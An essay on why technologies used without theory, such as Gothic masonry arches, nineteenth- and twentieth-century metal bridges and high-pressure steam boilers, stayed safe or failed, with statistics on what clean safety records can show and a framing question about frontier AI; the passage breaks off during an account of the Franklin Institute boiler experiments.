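# When technologies without a theory stayed safe, and whether frontier AI meets the same conditions

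## What it means to use a technology without a theory of it

An atheoretical technology is one that people use successfully without an accepted explanation of why it works or how it fails. This was normal for most of history. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. It is still fairly common in medicine. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022) points out in *Intellectual Debt* that the manufacturer of modafinil, a prescription drug that keeps people awake, states on the label that its mechanism is unknown. Regulators approve such drugs because trials show that they work and do acceptably little harm.

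Some technologies used without a theory stayed safe for centuries and others killed thousands of people, so safety must also depend on something else about the technology or on how people handle it.

### Rules and explanations

A user can know from trial that something works. A user can also know a rule for when it works, such as a proportion, a dose or a pressure limit. Many users never learn why it works. An empirical rule is a rule of practice that comes from experience rather than from a theory.

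In *Useful Knowledge as an Evolving System*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2002) divides useful knowledge into two categories. Propositional knowledge describes natural regularities, and prescriptive knowledge consists of instructions, like recipes. Every technique rests on some propositional knowledge, its "epistemic base", which can be wide or narrow. Mokyr calls a technique with the narrowest base, where people know only that it works, a "singleton technique". An empirical rule doesn't fit neatly into either category. It reads like a recipe, but it also records a regularity (this dose helps, twice this dose harms), so it widens the base slightly without explaining why the technique works.

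The Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis had a rule of this kind in the 19th century. He saw that far fewer mothers died when physicians and other staff washed their hands, but he could not say why. An explanation helps to persuade people as well as to predict. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a background essay for the economics prize that Mokyr shared, suggests that Semmelweis's ideas might have caught on earlier if he could have proved that dangerous bacteria existed and that washing killed them.

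Prediction matters more for safety. An empirical rule gives no guidance beyond the cases it came from. Mokyr argues that techniques with a narrow base of knowledge adapt badly to new circumstances. For example, someone who knows a safe dose but not why it is safe cannot tell whether a different patient will tolerate it. He also notes that the missing theory matters less when anyone can readily see whether a technique works, because people can then trust it on results alone. If the results are hard to check, or the technique may have unintended side effects, their confidence has to depend on what they know about the underlying process.

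People now ask about AI in these terms because machine learning produces working systems but no theory of how they work. Zittrain compares this to drug discovery by trial and error. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) adds that two neural networks can do equally well on their training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently on new inputs. Researchers disagree about whether testing and experience can make up for the missing theory.

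### Five conditions

Among technologies used without a theory, five conditions might distinguish those that stay safe from those that do not. This hypothesis needs to be checked against cases.

- *A bounded operating envelope.* The operating envelope is the range of sizes, loads, doses or settings within which people have tried the technology, and users stay inside it. A cook who always bakes the same loaf at the same temperature does this.
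- *Stable and repeatable units.* The unit is the thing whose uses count as repeats of one another, and it stays the same from use to use. Two tablets from one packet are interchangeable in a way that two wild mushrooms from one wood are not.
- *Fast and visible feedback.* The feedback delay, meaning the time between a harmful use and the moment someone can see the harm and trace it to its cause, is short. A hot pan burns at once, whereas a sunbather may wait decades for a skin cancer.
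- *Reversibility.* People can undo a use, a product or a decision fully and cheaply. A commuter who regrets a new route can take the old one tomorrow.
- *Low stakes in each single failure.* The stakes are the largest loss that one failure can cause. A dropped cup costs a cup.

People can sometimes arrange these conditions on purpose. According to The Roots of Progress' *Developing a technology with safety in mind*, no theory of the time was good enough to guide the Wright brothers. They discarded the published tables of aerodynamic data and took their own measurements in a wind tunnel they built. They often flew their glider from the ground, like a kite. When they rode in it, they stayed low over soft sand, so that mistakes showed immediately and usually did little harm. Otto Lilienthal, an earlier glider pilot, made many successful flights before he lost control, fell and broke his neck.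 The Wrights' precautions had limits, and Orville later crashed during a demonstration, killing his passenger.

Early X-ray technicians had no such warning. Unaware of any hazard, they calibrated their machines with their bare hands. The work must have looked safe from day to day, but many of them eventually needed their hands amputated.

### What a clean record can show

How much safety can anyone infer from a technology that has not failed yet? There is a simple calculation for this. Call each use, hour, mile or patient that counts towards the record an exposure. Suppose that every exposure carries the same probability of failure, *p*, and that exposures are independent of one another. One exposure passes without failure with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them in a row do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The calculation then looks for the value of *p* at which a clean record would be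 a 5% fluke:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

$$n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -2.996$$

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* failure-free exposures is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), crediting a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. They advised using it when *n* is above 30, though even at 20 it gives 15%, close to the exact 14%.

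After 3,000 uses without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a run of 3,000 uses without a failure would still happen about 5% of the time, and less often at any higher rate. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the record doesn't rule out a rate just under 1 in 1,000. At that rate, if a million people then used the technology once each, we would expect almost a thousand failures.

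A clean record over few cases is weak evidence of safety. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. These records were compatible with a true rate as high as 0.4% in one series and 12% in another. One series was published with the claim that the keyhole technique was the method of choice. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to claim this on the basis of a single study.

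The bound is easy to misread as an estimate. In *pharmacovigilance*, the collection and analysis of reports of harm from medicines already on sale, regulatory guidance calls for using 3/*n* when assigning a frequency to a side effect that no trial participant had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

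### How the conditions support the inference

The derivation depends on premises that arithmetic cannot check. Engineers call the argument for reusing a component because it has worked elsewhere a "proven-in-use" argument. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) lists what such an argument needs, and the list covers three of the five conditions.

They require a representative environment, meaning that future uses resemble past ones, and the bounded envelope is meant to ensure this. The Ariane 5 rocket reused a guidance component and its software from Ariane 4, and its engineers cut back on testing because the component had already worked there. But Ariane 5 accelerated harder sideways than Ariane 4. On its first flight, in 1996, this produced a value the software could not convert. The main and back-up computers both crashed, and the flight failed. Ariane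 4 flew 116 missions up to 2003, and Schäbe and Braband assume that the component worked in all of them. Even that full record would only have shown a failure rate below about 1 in 39 missions, and only for missions like Ariane 4's.

Users can also drift out of an envelope without deciding to. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of its software faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds, which took practice. By Schäbe and Braband's rough guess, the machines had treated about 50,000 patients without an accident by June 1985, which gives an upper bound on the accident rate of about 1 in 17,000. The next 50,000 or so treatments brought six overdoses, about 1 in 8,000. Because the usage figures are guesses and the accidents were few, this difference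 proves little by itself. The typing fault is better evidence that the early record did not represent later use.

When units are stable, each use repeats the others, so it makes sense to add the uses up. Schäbe and Braband apply this strictly and usually count a component as a different one once someone has fixed a bug in it. The fix may well be an improvement, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that it can also introduce a new fault. They add that a long further run without failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't.

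Failures can be counted only if feedback is fast and visible. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug caused no serious harm to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, in how many patients and for how long. If 3,000 patients take a drug and their doctors follow them for a month, the useful value of *n* is zero for a harm that takes ten years to appear.

Testing a technology by repeated use is more practical when each failure does little harm. Nobody knows the failure rate in advance, and if it is really 1 in 100, then 3,000 trials will produce about 30 failures. A baker can throw away 30 spoiled loaves. Where one failure could destroy a town, running the trials would be irresponsible, and people demand much lower failure rates in such cases anyway. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure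 condition per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying nonstop.

In their calculation, an observer starts with no prior opinion and watches a system run for some period without failure. The observer should then give only even odds that it will run for the same period again without failure. To be much more confident, the observer must have had strong grounds for confidence before the test began. A good theory or a long history of very similar designs can supply such grounds, but users of a new technology without a theory have neither.

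Reversibility, which the formula leaves out, determines what people can do with the evidence. If the 3,001st use reveals a serious fault, a clinic can stop giving a drug the same day, but a city can do much less about a material already in all its houses.

### Two further assumptions

Even with all five conditions in place, the rule of three can mislead if failures come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with one extra number, λ, the probability that a failure follows directly on another failure. The chance of *n* clean uses becomes

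$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)p}{1-p}\right)^{n-1}$$

If λ equals *p*, a failure makes the next one no more likely, and the formula reduces to (1 − *p*)^*n*. If λ is 0.9 instead, failures arrive in runs of ten on average. With the failure rate still at 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean uses rises from 5% to 74%. The upper bound on the failure rate that those uses support also rises, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100, because they are equivalent to only about 300 independent uses. At λ = 1 the formula becomes 1 − *p*, and 3,000 clean uses provide no more evidence than one.

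Failures can cluster because similar inputs tend to arrive together, and if one triggers a fault, the others may too. Similarly, a long run of successes may only mean that the inputs happened to be easy (*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 2022).

The calculation also assumes a passive object, such as a kettle, whose behaviour does not change in response to testing or regulation. An adaptive object changes in response to use, testing or regulation, as bacteria do under antibiotics, so old evidence can stop applying even though nobody has altered the product.

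### Survivorship bias

Studying only the old technologies still in use makes trial and error look safer than it was. This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons only from what lasted, and the usual illustration comes from the Second World War. In the version in Plus' *Selection and survivorship bias*, analysts found that bombers returning from missions were damaged mostly on the wings and tail, and wanted to reinforce those parts. The statistician Abraham Wald objected that these planes had perhaps come back because they were hit only there, so the armour belonged where they had no holes.

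People have embellished the scene in retelling it. Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), gave a less dramatic account. He remembered a series of memoranda on how to use the hits on returning planes to estimate how vulnerable each part was.

The bias can also distort a single safety record. A study of injured people that counts only those who reach the trauma unit leaves out everyone who died on the way, so it overstates the survival rate.

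Testing the five conditions requires examining technologies that killed people as well as those that did not. Finding that every safe technology gave fast feedback would support that condition only if the deadly ones gave slow feedback. If the deadly ones gave fast feedback too, the condition would not explain why some technologies were safe and others were not, and a study of only the safe ones would miss this. Even with both groups, a few hand-picked historical cases can rule out a condition more easily than they can confirm it.

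## Stone arches and the metal bridges that followed them

The masonry arch is probably the clearest case of a technology that people used for centuries without a theory and mostly without disaster. Builders in Mesopotamia made small arches for tombs about 6,000 years ago. The Romans spanned 43 metres with the dome of the Pantheon, and medieval masons raised stone vaults more than 40 metres above the floor. *Galileo was Wrong* (Huerta, 2006) notes that engineers applied a scientific theory of structures only from the nineteenth century, when almost all of these buildings were already old.

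The engineers who built the large metal bridges knew far more mechanics than the masons, but some of their bridges collapsed. Both groups kept building larger bridges, so comparing them is a good test of the first of the five conditions, a bounded operating envelope.

### The masons' rules

A late Gothic manuscript on the design of a choir, the eastern arm of a church, says the wall should be one tenth of the vault's span thick, and the buttresses, which prop the wall from outside, three tenths of the span deep. Masons then derived the sizes of the stone ribs and window bars from the thickness of the wall. Huerta reports that other Gothic rules gave buttresses about a quarter of the span, while Renaissance builders, whose vaults were heavier, used between a third and a half.

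Some rules needed no arithmetic. In one, the mason divided the curve of the arch into three equal parts, drew a line from one of the dividing points to the nearer foot of the arch, and extended it by its own length. The end of the line marked the depth of the buttress. For a semicircular arch, this depth is exactly a quarter of the span.

In *Why ancient cathedrals stand up*, the engineer Jacques Heyman says that builders found these shapes by trial and error. He traces numerical rules of this kind back to a builder's manual of about 600 BC, part of which survives in the biblical book of Ezekiel. These empirical rules include no figure for the strength of the stone and no upper limit on size, so a mason could apply the same ratio to a span of 10 metres or 100.

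### Galileo's objection

In his 1638 book on the strength of materials, Galileo argued that ratios alone could not be enough. If a builder enlarges a structure by a factor *k* in every direction and uses the same material, its volume, and so its weight, grows by *k*³, but the cross-sections that carry the weight grow only by *k*². The stress, or force per unit area, therefore grows by *k*. Doubling the structure's size multiplies its weight by eight, its cross-sections by four and the stress by two, and at some size it must break. Galileo used this square-cube law to explain why a giant animal would need disproportionately thick bones, and he thought it also ruled out enormous palaces and temples.

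Many historians of engineering agreed with him and treated the masons' rules as a mistake. Huerta thinks this view is contradictory, because builders who followed those rules produced the Pantheon and the cathedrals. This argument is weak by itself because of survivorship bias. His better argument comes from mechanics.

### How an arch stands

Each stone in an arch presses on its neighbours. An engineer can treat the pressure across any joint as a single force acting at one point. The line through these points, from one end of the arch to the other, is the *line of thrust*. The horizontal part of the force is the same at every joint, but the vertical part grows towards the foot because each joint carries the weight of all the stones above it, so the line gets steeper on the way down. The arch still pushes outwards at its foot, so it needs a buttress.

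The English scientist Robert Hooke described the shape of this line in 1675. A hanging chain can only pull, and it settles into the curve in which its pulls balance its weight. If we could freeze the curve and turn it upside down, every pull would become a push, making an arch in pure compression. David Gregory added in 1697 that an arch of some other shape can still stand if an inverted chain fits inside its thickness. A semicircular arch can therefore stand if it is thick enough, even though a hanging chain does not form a semicircle.

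The rule for combining forces dates from the late sixteenth century, but Huerta (2024), in *El análisis gráfico de equilibrio de arcos, bóvedas y edificios*, finds that architects and engineers did not use it with the line of thrust as a drawing-board method until the middle of the nineteenth.

Heyman put the subject on a firmer footing in 1966 with three assumptions about masonry:

1. Stone has unlimited strength in compression.
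2. Masonry has no strength in tension, so any joint can open.
3. Stones do not slide over one another.

None of them is exactly true. The first is reasonable as long as stresses are low, and the second is cautious, since mortar does hold a little. The third relies on friction, which is high between stones.

Under these assumptions an arch can fail only by folding. Where the line of thrust reaches the edge of the masonry, the joint opens on the opposite side and the stones can turn about the point of contact, like a hinge. When builders remove the temporary timber frame under a new arch, the arch pushes its supports slightly apart and cracks at three places. The three hinges this creates are harmless, but a fourth can turn the arch into a moving linkage and make it collapse.

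The *safe theorem* follows from the same assumptions. If an engineer can find one set of internal forces that balances the loads and lies everywhere within the masonry, the structure cannot collapse under those loads. These forces need not be the real ones. Heyman's memoir, *Skeletons*, shortens this to "If a structure can stand, then it will", and illustrates it with a four-legged café table. One leg may be a fraction of a millimetre off the pavement, and nobody knows which, so nobody can calculate the true force in each leg. A calculation that assumes all four legs touch the ground describes only one possible state of the table, but by the theorem that is enough to design the legs.

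The guarantee covers only the loads that the engineer considered, which may not include a violent earthquake, and it no longer holds if stones start to crush or slide.

### Why the rules worked at any size

Whether a line of thrust fits inside an arch depends only on the arch's shape. If an arch is enlarged in proportion, its line of thrust grows with it and stays in the same relative place. The thinnest semicircular arch that can stand has a thickness of about 1/18 of its span, whether the span is 5 metres or 50. Engineers get a margin of safety by building the arch two or three times that thickness.

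Stress does rise with size, exactly as Galileo thought. The question is how close it comes to crushing the stone, and we can work this out for a semicircular arch of span *s* and thickness *t*, where *t* is twice the minimum. Half of the arch is a curved strip of length π*s*/4. If the stone weighs γ per cubic metre, then for each metre of width this strip weighs γ*t*π*s*/4, and the whole of that weight comes down at one foot. The line of thrust runs off centre there, so suppose, as Huerta's formula implies, that the weight presses on only half of the thickness. The stress is then

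$$\sigma=\frac{\gamma t\,\pi s/4}{t/2}=\frac{\pi}{2}\,\gamma s$$

The thickness cancels out, and the stress is simply proportional to the span.

Huerta's example stone is a medium sandstone that weighs 20 kilonewtons per cubic metre and crushes at 20 newtons per square millimetre (N/mm²). The formula gives a stress of about 0.31 N/mm² for a 10-metre arch and 1.26 N/mm² for a 40-metre arch, which are only 1.6% and 6.3% of the crushing strength. An arch of this stone would have to span roughly 640 metres before its feet crushed. Even if the designer allows no more than a fifth of the crushing strength, the limit is about 128 metres. The longest medieval arch, over the river Adda at Trezzo in Italy, spanned 72 metres, and nobody built a longer one until after 1900.

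Real buildings have similar margins. Huerta gives an average stress of 1.7 N/mm² in the main piers of St Peter's in Rome and 1.3 N/mm² in those of Beauvais cathedral. In round figures, Heyman puts the stress at less than a tenth of the crushing strength in the piers under a cathedral tower, a hundredth in flying buttresses and the webs of vaults, and a thousandth in infill panels.

A designer who worried only about strength would build a dangerous arch. For an 18-metre span, the minimum thickness is about 1 metre, and Huerta calculates that another 8 centimetres is enough to keep the stress acceptable. The stone would be in no danger of crushing, but the arch would be on the verge of folding up. Removing weight also reduces stress, but that weight may be holding the line of thrust in place. At Palma cathedral in Mallorca, the builders put stone pyramids on top of the vaults, where no one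 in the church can see them. A restorer who removed them as useless load could bring down part of the building.

The masons repeatedly built beyond the largest span or height on record, but they stayed within a known range of proportions, and the stability of masonry depends on proportion rather than size. They had no theory from which to learn this, and knew only that buildings with these proportions stayed up.

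### The collapses at Beauvais

Beauvais Cathedral, in northern France, has the highest vaults built in the Middle Ages, at about 48 metres, and part of them fell. *Cathédrale de Beauvais* (Vernhes, Renault and Zotna, 2024) gives the chronology. Work on a new choir followed a fire in 1225. In the 1250s, when the two lower storeys were complete, the bishop apparently decided to abandon the planned proportions and add about five metres to the top storey. The clergy moved into the choir in 1272. On 29 November 1284, vaults in its straight part collapsed, and repairs went on until 1340.

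The cause of the 1284 collapse at Beauvais Cathedral is still unsettled. Rodríguez Elizalde (2025), in *Beauvais Cathedral*, collects explanations from ten authors or teams, beginning in 1854 with the architect Eugène Viollet-le-Duc. He thought the mortar in the masonry beside some slender stone shafts high in the buttressing had settled over the years, until the shafts took too much of the load and snapped. Maury Wolfe and Robert Mark tested a scale model in 1976 and concluded that changing winds had cracked a pier. *History of Beauvais Cathedral*, on the cathedral's own website, attributes the collapse to a probable storm. Mario Como, in *The Collapse of the Beauvais Cathedral in 1284* (2009), investigated creep buckling, in which a slender pier bends slowly sideways under a constant load until it gives way.

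Heyman's analysis showed that the choir was stable, and it had stood for 12 years before it collapsed, so he looked for a cause outside the design, such as slow settlement of the ground. Quintas (1995), in *A Study Of Structural Behaviour Of Beauvais Cathedral*, was not convinced that this made the collapse an accident. In the state he analysed, the arches running across the choir could not carry the load from the vault, and one unstable part may have been enough to cause the collapse.

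The ground now seems unlikely to have caused the collapse. Vernhes and colleagues note that the gravel and chalk under the cathedral drain too freely to go on settling for years. The medieval repairers also made the upper masonry heavier without altering the foundations, so they must have trusted the foundations. Vernhes and colleagues argue that the simplest explanation is the decision in the 1250s to build higher vaults on supports proportioned for lower ones.

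If that is right, Beauvais fits the envelope condition well. The builders were safe while they kept to tried proportions and ran into trouble when they went beyond them, even though the stress in the piers was low. If Como is right, Beauvais fits less well. Buckling under self-weight gets worse as a pier grows, even when its proportions stay the same, so piers built by a rule made only of ratios would still have failed at some height.

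The causes of the second collapse at Beauvais are clearer. Between 1563 and 1569 builders put a tower and spire over the crossing, where the arms of the church meet. With its piers it weighed about 10,000 tonnes. The choir and the two side arms supported the crossing on three sides, but the nave that should have supported the fourth had not been built. Witnesses described a slow and visible failure over months and even years, but this warning did not save the tower. Pieces of stone fell on 29 April 1573, and one of the tower's supports gave way the next day. Vernhes and colleagues think the soil may have hastened the collapse, but they blame the load and the missing nave.

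### The failures nobody recorded

Trial and error implies that other buildings fell, but neither Heyman nor Huerta counts them, and it is hard to see how anyone could. An arch that is too thin will usually fall as soon as the builders remove the timber frame. They would then clear up the stones and try again, probably with the same ones. Beauvais is famous because it was enormous and much of it is still there. A village vault that fell in its first week would have left nothing for a historian to find.

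We cannot infer the failure rate of Gothic building from the surviving cathedrals, because they may be most of what the masons built or a fairly small part of it. The early failures suggest one reason trial and error was tolerable. Builders often learned immediately that an arch was bad, before the building had a congregation in it.

Modern engineers can make up for the missing record of failures by testing the masons' rules instead of counting the surviving bridges. Monaco (2025), in *Geometrical proportioning of masonry arch bridges*, catalogues the empirical formulas in treatises from the Renaissance to the early twentieth century and evaluates their reliability with modern calculations. Many bridges in use today follow such proportions. If a rule passes this kind of check, the number of failures missing from the record does not matter. The masons lacked the theory needed for the check,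 so they had to rely on what they and their teachers had seen stand or fall.

### Metal bridges

Iron and steel structures tend to consist of long, slender members, whereas a stone pier is stocky. A slender member in compression can buckle, bowing sideways and giving way, at a load far below the one that would crush the material. A light bridge deck can also move dangerously in the wind. Strength and stiffness mattered a great deal in these bridges, so Galileo's warning about size applied.

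In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker examined 143 structural accidents and identified a series of metal bridges in which a well-established design suddenly failed. The forensic engineer Sean Brady summarises their study, and Henry Petroski, a historian of engineering failure, retells the cases in American Scientist (2004).

**The Dee Bridge, 1847.** Railway engineers of the 1840s joined cast-iron beams end to end to cross longer gaps, and added wrought-iron ties as a precaution. Beams longer than about 30 feet were uncommon, but the bridge over the river Dee at Chester, the longest of its type, spanned almost 100 feet. The government's inspector disliked the design but passed it in 1846, and virtually admitted that he did so because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. The bridge fell in 1847, just after workers had added a load of gravel to the roadbed. Engineers had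 expected the ties to provide a reserve of strength, but the ties instead squeezed and bent the beams, which twisted and buckled sideways. This kind of buckling had hardly mattered in short beams, but it became critical at the new length.

**The Tay Bridge, 1879.** This bridge at Dundee in Scotland was the longest in the world, but none of its many spans was longer than engineers were used to. In a storm in late December, its highest girders blew into the river with a train and 75 passengers. The designer, Thomas Bouch, had assumed a maximum wind force barely a fifth of what the bridge may have met that night. A more recent study of enlarged photographs found many broken fastenings and concluded that passing trains had shaken a loose structure until the metal fatigued. On either account, an engineer who defined the envelope by span would have judged the bridge to be well inside it. The wind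 load exceeded experience, and perhaps the repeated shaking by trains did too.

After the Tay disaster, engineers in Scotland built the Forth Bridge as a cantilever, in which arms reach out from the piers towards each other. It succeeded, and others copied the design. The Quebec Bridge was to have a main span of 1,800 feet, almost 100 feet longer than the Forth's, which was not a huge step beyond experience. It collapsed during construction in 1907 when members in compression buckled. Of the 86 workers on it, 11 survived. A royal commission criticised the engineers' disorganised work and their inadequate respect for the size of the structure.

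**The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, 1940.** This suspension bridge in the state of Washington had the third-longest suspended span in the world, but it was more unusual for how slender and light it was. The span was 72 times as long as the deck was wide, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge in New York. The deck weighed under 6,000 pounds per foot, against 31,000 for the New York bridge. In a 42-mile-per-hour wind, the deck's own movements destroyed it. Investigators found that the design complied with accepted practice, which did not account for the dynamic effect of wind.

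Two box-girder bridges, one at Milford Haven in Wales and the West Gate in Melbourne, collapsed during construction in 1970. Their main members were hollow boxes of welded steel plate. Plates are never perfectly flat, and welding leaves stresses locked inside them. Designers could neglect both effects in earlier, smaller box girders, but in these larger ones they made the plates buckle.

### What Sibly and Walker concluded

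All five cases involved accepted types of bridge, and the designers could calculate a good deal about them. But their methods left out or badly underestimated the effect that brought each bridge down. In the summary that Brady quotes, the accidents happened through "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". A factor that had been secondary in the early examples of a design became the most important one as the bridges grew, and nobody had a reason to check it because it had never caused trouble.

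Doubling the size of a masonry arch did not change how it might fail, at least up to spans far longer than anyone attempted, but lengthening an iron girder or thinning a bridge deck could introduce a different kind of failure. An operating envelope protects people only if they define it by the quantities that control failure, and without an adequate theory they may not know which quantities those are.

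Engineers sometimes had the knowledge they needed and then lost it. Wind had wrecked suspension bridges from 1818 onwards, and in the 1850s John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied those failures and stiffened his decks with trusses and diagonal cables. This worked so well that later designers stopped thinking about the danger, came to regard his cables as redundant, and gradually left them out. Engineers also had recent warnings before Tacoma, when wind moved the decks of several new suspension bridges, slightly at the Golden Gate and almost destructively at the Thousand Islands Bridge on the St Lawrence river. Brady reports similar warnings before the other four failures. Engineers therefore had visible feedback from these bridges but did not connect it with the possibility of collapse.

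### The thirty-year cycle

The five dates are 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and about 1970, so the gaps between them are 32, 28, 33 and about 30 years. Sibly and Walker suggested that thirty years might be long enough for a communication gap to open between one generation of engineers and the next. A young engineer learns a method that works, the people who knew its limits retire, and someone eventually extends it beyond those limits. Sibly and Walker offered the timing only as a point for discussion.

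Petroski took this further, speculating in the early 1990s that the next major failure would come around 2000, most likely in a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from straight cables fixed to towers. No completed cable-stayed bridge collapsed. Instead, two new footbridges swayed so much that their owners had to close them, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris in 1999 and the Millennium Bridge in London in 2000. Walkers push slightly sideways with each step, and designers had ignored this force. Once the deck began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it move more. Petroski counts these closures as fulfilling his prediction because an effect that had been negligible in smaller footbridges became critical in these two. He names about 2030 as the next test.

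There are good reasons to doubt the cycle, which rests on only five collapses from a list of 143 accidents. If the first collapse is fixed in 1847 and the last in 1970, and the other three fall in random years between them, the chance that all four gaps will be between 28 and 33 years is roughly 1 in 2,000. But someone free to choose those three from just 25 accidents has 2,300 possible combinations, and on average about one of them will be as evenly spaced by luck. Sibly and Walker selected their cases by type of failure, not by date, so this does not prove that the pattern is a coincidence, but a little latitude in deciding which accidents qualify would be enough to produce it.

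The later additions show more clearly how much latitude there is in choosing which failures count. The footbridges were included although they did not collapse and nobody had predicted their near-failures. Petroski leaves out the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis, which collapsed in 2007, because the cause was undersized connecting plates and not a new type of behaviour. Leaving it out is consistent with the theory, but if near-failures can count and actual collapses can be excluded, it is hard to say what would refute a cycle.

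The explanation of how the bridges failed is better supported than the cycle, because it does not depend on the dates and there is physical evidence for each case. But it also has a selection problem, because a study of accidents leaves out the designs that engineers extended safely, such as the Forth Bridge. We therefore cannot use it to estimate how risky a given step beyond experience was.

Cable-stayed bridges may be one of the successes. Through the 1990s their spans grew beyond what the early designers had imagined, and their cables began to shake. On the Dong Ting Lake Bridge in China, cables 10 inches thick swung by as much as 4 feet. Engineers did not fully understand the aerodynamics, but they took the movement seriously and fitted dampers, which reduced it to acceptable levels. Petroski worried that this would make designers confident that they could always fix a problem after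 it appeared. Fixing a problem afterward works when a cable shakes visibly for months, but it would not have prevented the collapse of the Quebec Bridge.

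## High-pressure steam boilers

James Watt's engines ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi). Higher pressure would have given more power at less cost, but Watt opposed it because he expected the boilers to explode. His patent expired in 1800, and Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England soon designed high-pressure engines. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who studies software safety, tells this history in a 1992 essay, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

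The new engines suited the Mississippi and the Ohio, where boats had to be light but strong enough to travel against the current. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) puts their pressure at 50 to 125 psi at first and more than 200 psi by the mid-1850s. Builders were therefore working at pressures far above those Watt had used, and they knew much more about engines than about boilers.

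The US Commissioner of Patents counted 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848, which killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097. The economist David Denault later revised the deaths for roughly this period down to 2,221. These failures were hard to overlook. When the *Knoxville* blew up at a New Orleans wharf in 1850, one of its boilers landed in the ladies' cabin of another steamer. Yet explosions remained common for decades, so fast and visible feedback was not enough to make boilers safe.

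### Why explosions taught people so little

A boiler explosion destroys much of the evidence of its cause. The water in a working boiler is far hotter than its normal boiling point, and only the pressure keeps it liquid. If a plate splits, the pressure drops, and some of the water turns to steam and tears the boiler apart. Edward Marten, the chief engineer of a British boiler insurer, had seen many wrecks. In *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872), he explains that investigators often confused this later damage with the first crack.

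The damage was so severe that many people doubted ordinary steam could have caused it. Some thought the water had split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. Others thought cold water had touched red-hot metal and flashed into steam at enormous pressure, and a few blamed electricity. In 1866, a Leicester jury still accepted a version of the gas theory, although Marten thought a badly placed manhole had weakened the boiler and caused the explosion.

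Explosions did immediate harm, but the feedback delay was often long because people misread what had caused them. Corrosion made the delay longer. Two boilers at Aberaman in Wales exploded together in 1864 after corrosive water from iron mines had worn away their plates for about eight years. People had seen the corrosion but did not think it was dangerous.

Crews also overrode the main safety device, the safety valve, which lets steam out when the pressure is high enough to lift a weight. A heavier weight allows a higher pressure. A letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law at the West* describes crews hanging extra weight on the valves to keep another boat from beating them. On the *Edward Bates*, which exploded in 1848, the weight corresponded to 206 psi, according to the inquiry report in US Deadly Events' *1848 — Aug 12, Steamer Edward Bates boiler explosion*. Crews also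 needed power for safety, because a boat that ran short of it in a swift current could hit the rocks and drown its passengers. Bernhardt thinks this is partly why engineers disliked any device that limited pressure. Most runs with extra weight on the valve must have ended safely, which would have made the habit look reasonable.

The great majority of steamboat boiler explosions happened at or near docks. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, explain that crews kept the fires going at stops to save time, but the pumps that supplied water to the boiler ran off the main engine and stopped with it. The water level fell, and the fire overheated and weakened the exposed metal. Steamboat engineers knew from experience that low water and explosions went together, but they did not know why.

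Engineers, who might have served an apprenticeship of only three months, received much of the blame. Leveson objects that hardly anyone criticised the designers, and Marten's records support her. He listed 1,046 explosions, on land and water, and could assign a cause to 649. About 21% of those came from excess pressure and 18% from low water, scale or a badly set boiler. Nearly all of the other 60% or so came from wear, corrosion, faulty construction and weak internal tubes. Marten warned that many of the assigned causes were probably wrong, but the causes he recorded do not suggest that careless crews were the main problem.

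Blame also depended on who was investigating. Jean-Baptiste Fressoz's *The Political Economy of Safety Standards* finds that French state engineers often blamed workers after an explosion, because a boiler in poor condition would have reflected badly on their own inspections. British insurers preferred to hold owners responsible, since owners who feared liability would buy insurance.

### The Franklin Institute's experiments

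In February 1830 a boiler on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed about 60 people. The House of Representatives asked the Treasury Secretary to investigate, and he funded experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, a society for promoting the mechanical arts. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes this as the first time the federal government paid for private research. The work ran from 1831 to 1836 under the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache.

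One group built a glass boiler 14 inches long, in which they could watch the water, and an iron one 3 feet long. They tested the popular theories one at a time:

- Water did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler.
- When they injected water into a boiler full of very hot, dry steam, the pressure fell. The more water they added, the further it fell, which was the opposite of what the flash theory predicted.
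- In a quarry outside the city they fed steam gradually into a boiler until it burst. Western boatmen had believed that only a sudden rise in pressure could cause an explosion.

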